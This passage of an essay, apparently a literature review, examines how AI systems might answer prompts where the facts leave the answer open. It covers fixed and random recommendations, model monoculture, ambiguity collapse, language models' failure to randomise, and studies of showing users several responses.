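| Always give the same response | "Student A", every time | Students like B always lose. | One standard applies everywhere, though no committee chose it. |
| Choose at random | A or B, by a fair draw | Students like B win about half the time. | A committee can ask again until it gets the answer it wants. |
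| Present several | "A if merit comes first, B if need does" | The results depend on each committee. | A committee that is stuck may stay stuck. |
| Decline | An explanation that the facts don't settle it | The results depend on each committee. | The committee gets no help. |

The random policy changes who loses, but not how many lose. Suppose B applies for five scholarships, each time against a student like A. If the system always recommends A and the committees follow it, B wins none. With a separate fair draw each time, B's chance of winning at least one is $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%. The draws have to be separate because if the company tossed a coin once and built the result into the system, B would have a 50% chance of losing all five.

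A random recommendation can also mislead. If the system picks A at random and then writes that A deserves the money for having better grades, readers may wrongly think it recommended A because of the grades.

Declining can still favor one candidate, depending on what happens next. If the committee's rules apply last year's standard whenever members can't agree, and that standard was merit, A gets the scholarship.

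### Picking and choosing

A fixed or random answer is easier to defend for some prompts than for others. In the 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People choose among options when the act of taking one is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). They pick when their preferences are symmetrical, so they have no reason to take one option over the others.

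The standard example of picking is a shopper facing a shelf of identical soup cans. According to Pettigrew's review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, the 1977 paper points out that picking is more common than it seems, because people often don't know how their options differ, or know but don't care.

Shoppers can avoid dithering by making a second-order decision (a decision about how to decide), such as always taking the can on the left. This doesn't mean they prefer that can. Similarly, if a model always answers "camel" when asked to name a desert animal, that isn't evidence that "camel" is a better answer than "scorpion". No one needs to justify giving one rather than the other.

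Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Defending a choice requires defending the reason behind it, while for a pick it should be enough to show that the reasons didn't favour another option. Stone also distinguishes picking from holding a formal lottery.

In the scholarship case, unlike the soup case, A's grades and B's need are both reasons the committee cares about. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) calls situations like this "Hard Cases", in which reasons support each option but weighing them against each other doesn't settle the choice. A committee that picked between the students arbitrarily, as if choosing a soup can, would be ignoring those reasons.

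A decision-maker can adopt a rule for breaking deadlocks. Pettigrew describes how Ullmann-Margalit applied this idea to the presumption of innocence, under which a court acquits when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A shopper can favour the left-hand of two identical cans just for convenience, but societies favour acquittal because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Letting judges toss a coin would be unjust. A scholarship committee could likewise decide to favour the poorer student whenever it is deadlocked, because that student probably has fewer other ways to pay. This is a substantive decision, and the committee has a better claim to make it than the company that runs the model.

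Sometimes even the user's own preferences can't determine which response is best. Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Opting* that very large personal decisions need separate treatment, as very small ones do, because the large ones transform the person who makes them. For example, becoming a parent may change what someone values, but a model that asks about the user's values learns only the present ones. Pettigrew notes that it isn't clear whether the earlier or the later values should count. A response can describe both, whereas a simple "yes" or "no" would hide this uncertainty.

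### The charge of arbitrariness

Someone might object to the policy of always recommending A as follows:

1. A and B are both reasonable recommendations.
2. So a system that always recommends A does so arbitrarily.
3. An arbitrary decision wrongs the person who loses by it.
4. So the system wrongs B.

Whether the recommendation is arbitrary depends on what "arbitrary" means. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider several meanings in their work on automated decisions by employers and lenders. If it means unpredictable or not governed by a rule, always recommending A isn't arbitrary. If it means lacking a reason, A's better grades are a reason for the recommendation, but the system has no reason to put grades ahead of need.

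Creel and Hellman reject the idea that arbitrary decisions generally wrong the people they affect. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces. This is a poor way to find good workers, so it harms the employer's own interests. But it would wrong the rejected applicants only if the employer owed it to them to pursue those interests efficiently, and it's hard to see why it would. Creel and Hellman think that when people do have a complaint, it is often because of some other wrong. For example, an employer who rejects someone because of race wrongs that person even if the policy is profitable. Similarly, if the committee's advertisement for the scholarship promised to award it based on need, B could complain that the committee broke its promise.

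This is persuasive for private employers but less so for courts and public bodies, which owe people reasoned decisions in a way that private employers don't. Creel and Hellman allow for this by making an exception where other rights require non-arbitrary decisions.

Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned with what happens when everyone uses the same system. An applicant rejected by one eccentric employer can apply to another with different quirks, but if a single system replaces a thousand managers, its quirks can shut that applicant out of every job. They argue that this exclusion is a serious harm, which grows with the number of employers using the system and the importance of the opportunity. If one committee always favours grades, B loses one scholarship, but if every committee does, B may not be able to afford a degree.

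On this account, uniformity causes the harm, so a system whose decisions are based on good reasons can cause it too. If the decisions are arbitrary, however, there are no such reasons to justify them. The objection to always recommending A therefore fails for a single committee, but a different objection, to the uniformity itself, succeeds if most committees rely on the same system.

The remedy, then, is to make decisions less uniform. Breaking up a monopoly might not be enough, because competing companies often train their systems on the same data. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, add that developers make their models more alike when they adopt popular methods without checking whether they suit the task. They mention controlled randomness as one way to counter this.

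But randomising among models helps a person only if the models disagree about them. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one reason why having many equally good models hasn't brought the benefits researchers expected: structural biases can lead all of those models to rate some qualified people as risky.

### How much models agree

The severity of the problem depends partly on whether different models make the same decisions. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four variations of the prompt. The models included leading commercial ones and open ones with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters. The models' decisions were similar, but people rarely faced rejection everywhere with no recourse. Changing the prompt also varied a single model's decisions somewhat.

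This is reassuring for prediction tasks, but less so for a choice between merit and need, where no later outcome shows which answer was right. Models can disagree widely on questions of value, as they did about whether to break a profitable contract, and give nearly identical responses to open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Variety among 50 models also offers little reassurance if most committees use the same one.

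It is also unclear how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that excess agreement can virtually disappear under some definitions of independence, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the analyst includes.

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%, of the questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. If their mistakes were independent within each group, they would agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. An observed agreement of 66% would therefore look too high if we ignored difficulty, but normal if we accounted for it.

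That doesn't make the harm to an excluded person subjective. B loses every scholarship whether the models agree because of shared quirks or because B's application is hard to judge.

### Correct, unbiased and decisive

Venugopal, whose paper is the source of the scholarship example, conjectures that no response to such a prompt can be correct, unbiased and decisive at once. The paper, from May 2026, takes its inspiration from a theorem in computing, which says that when the connection between parts of a networked system fails, the system can't guarantee both that its data are consistent and that it answers every request. Venugopal's conjecture is

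$$D(x)\Rightarrow\neg(C\land N\land U)$$

where $D(x)$ means that prompt $x$ is underdetermined. $C$, or strong correctness, means that the facts in the prompt entail the response. $N$, or strict non-bias, means that the response doesn't present one answer as better unless the facts justify this or the response states the extra assumption it relies on. $U$, or decisive utility, means that the response gives a concrete answer.

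By these definitions, the conflict arises even without bias. If the facts entailed that A should get the scholarship, they would rule out B, and the prompt wouldn't be underdetermined. So no decisive answer can be strongly correct. The conjecture is true for the scholarship, but it mostly restates what it means for the facts to leave the question open.

When a prompt has several reasonable responses, the trilemma applies to choosing between answers that exclude each other, but not to picking one of several compatible answers. For example, "camel" is a decisive answer to "Name a desert animal". General knowledge is enough to show that it is correct, and giving it doesn't imply that "scorpion" is worse.

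Here is how five responses to the committee compare:

| Response | Strongly correct | Strictly unbiased | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A should get it." | No | No | Yes |
| "This recommendation puts merit first, so A should get it." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "A fair draw selected A." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "If merit comes first, A. If need comes first, B." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The facts given don't settle it." | Yes | Yes | No |

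The second column follows Venugopal's verbal definition, which makes an exception for responses that state their assumption. The paper's formal argument counts any response that selects A or B as biased, so it leaves out the exception that makes the definition plausible.

Venugopal accepts that weaker standards ease the conflict. If $F_x$ is the set of facts in the prompt and $\theta$ is a stated criterion, a response $y$ is conditionally correct when

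$$F_x\cup\{\theta\}\models y$$

so that the facts and the criterion together entail it. The labelled recommendation of A passes this test. It is also decisive and open about its assumption, which is probably as much as a committee could ask of it. But stating a standard doesn't justify it. B still loses, and members in a hurry might treat merit as settled just because the response began with it.

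The conditional answer avoids that risk but leaves the committee to decide. Venugopal recommends conditional answers when several criteria are plausible, and a recommendation with stated assumptions when the user needs a decision. Venugopal also warns that a balanced response isn't automatically correct. "Both students are equally deserving" is itself a claim, and nothing in the prompt supports it.

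### Silent decisions about contested words

Models often don't state the standard they applied. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a hiring manager who asks which applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or how well someone works in a team. A model may choose one of these meanings without saying so and name an applicant, leaving the manager to think the assessment was objective.

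They call this *ambiguity collapse*, which happens when a model gives a single resolution of a term that has several legitimate interpretations and so bypasses the discussion by which people normally settle its meaning. (They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vague words like "tall".)

People and models both settle the meaning of words without consulting anyone, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models do it on a much larger scale, and that users may be more inclined to treat a model's polished answer as final. When a court or a medical body interprets a term, people can also identify who made the decision and have ways to contest it.

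Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a US insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning, and it answered that the installation could count, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Critics of this use of models tend to focus on such inconsistency, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that the word has a single correct meaning for a model to find. They would be more worried if every model had answered yes, because the agreement would make an open question look settled.

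Their concern goes further than Creel and Hellman's. Uniform decisions could do harm even if nobody lost a job or a scholarship, because people would stop arguing about what words like "qualified" ought to mean. They support this with arguments and examples but don't measure how often it happens. They also concede that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and that this is a problem only when it leads to one of the harms they describe.

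Making every interpretation explicit also has a drawback, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise. Diplomats sometimes leave a clause vague so that countries with different aims can all sign it. Similarly, the donors behind a scholarship might agree to support "deserving" students only because each understands the word differently. A system that made them rank merit and need could break up the agreement. But the committee can't avoid the issue for long, because it has to give the money to someone.

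For content moderation, the paper describes a system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, it sends the post to the people who write the policy. This catches terms that the model interprets inconsistently, but it would miss a contested term that the model resolves the same way every time.

### Drawing lots with a language model

A company that wants a model to randomise its responses may not succeed by telling it to. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate request for each answer. When the requested probability of "1" was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in only 2 of 100 runs. Across the full range of probabilities, it almost always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Raising the temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference,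 and seven other models behaved the same way.

So if the committee asked for a draw that gave A a 49% chance, B would win nearly every time. An even draw could also be skewed. When Gemini had to choose between pairs of words at 50% each, it favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien". On average, it chose a given word 75.5% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 62.6% when it came second, so the order in which the committee listed the students could affect who won.

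A model can work out the right odds and still fail to choose according to them. In one test, models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes that matched it equally well, choosing each gene with a probability proportional to its activity. All five models tested worked out the correct proportions but nearly always chose the more active gene.

Asking a model for several draws in one response brings the average closer to the target because the model can compensate for its earlier answers, but it also makes the results too regular. If each of ten draws has a 15% chance of being "1", random sampling would produce three or more 1s about 18% of the time. Four of the five models usually produced exactly one, and Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8% of runs.

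These models date from 2025 or earlier, though 2026 research on choosing among equally likely options found much the same failure. The simple remedy is to have ordinary software make the random draw. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the correct distribution when asked to do it by writing code. It is harder to recognise when a request calls for a random draw and which options to include.

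### Describing the range of answers

To present several responses, a system needs to know what they are. It could ask the model to describe the answers it might give, but *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger et al., 2025) found that even advanced reasoning models struggle to do this. If the question is about the main city of France, a good description might be "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille or Toulouse", with the stated chances matching how often the model gives each answer.

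Researchers developed a measure called SelfReflect to test how well a summary describes a model's possible answers to a question. They start with the summary and 50 sampled answers. They then take another answer from the same model, hide one word, and have a second model predict it twice, once from the summary and once from the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. The researchers repeat this for many words and answers and average the differences between the two predictions.

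On 1,000 questions, SelfReflect gave a better score to a good summary than to one with altered facts 99.8% of the time. It scored a complete summary above an accurate one that left out some possibilities 94.2% of the time. A language model asked to judge the summaries directly picked the complete one in that second comparison 47.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Sampling several answers and then having a model summarise them did work. A system that presents alternatives should therefore probably rerun the prompt instead of relying on the model's description of itself. But an accurate summary covers only the answers the model gives. If the model recommends A in all 50 runs, the summary will list only A, and the committee will never see the case for B.

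### What people do with several responses

Showing several responses might make users more cautious, but the evidence for this is thin. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university one GPT-4 response to a question, ten responses, and ten responses with the similarities highlighted. Each person saw all three displays for one of four questions, then rated the workload, their trust in the system and how humanlike it seemed. None of the differences was statistically significant. With so few people, that doesn't rule out a real effect. (*Beyond One Output* cites the study as showing that a single response encourages undue trust, which is more than it found.)

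The interviews suggest that people can draw the wrong conclusion from seeing several responses to the same prompt. Some participants took agreement among the responses as a sign of accuracy. But in one set of ten responses to a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother, eight began by naming Keira, who cannot have one because she is the oldest child in her family. Another participant, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the differing responses showed how knowledgeable the model was.

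The layout of the responses affects what people notice. *Beyond One Output* introduced GROVE, a tool that merges many responses into one diagram whose paths split where the wording differs. In three online studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people compared the diversity of two sets of responses more accurately with the diagram. A plain list worked better for finding specific differences or understanding a single set. A committee comparing the arguments for A and B would probably do better with the list.

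Even a good list doesn't explain why the responses differ. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows the decisions behind an answer and lets users change them. For the question "Should we fear death?", the user might first decide whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. After a series of these decisions, the user reaches an answer and can go back to see where a different decision would have led. A language model writes the options, and the system checks that they are distinct and that none is missing. For the scholarship, one decision would be whether merit or need comes first, and another might be how large a difference in grades must be to count.

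Fifteen people tried the system for philosophy, poetry, or writing rules for how an AI assistant should handle controversial requests. They reported that it helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore the alternatives, but the sample was small and these are their own impressions. The philosophy group wrote essays after using ChatGPT and revised them after using the new system, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

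The interface depends on the model including the right decisions. If the model leaves out the question of whether need should count, the committee can explore every path offered and still not reach B.
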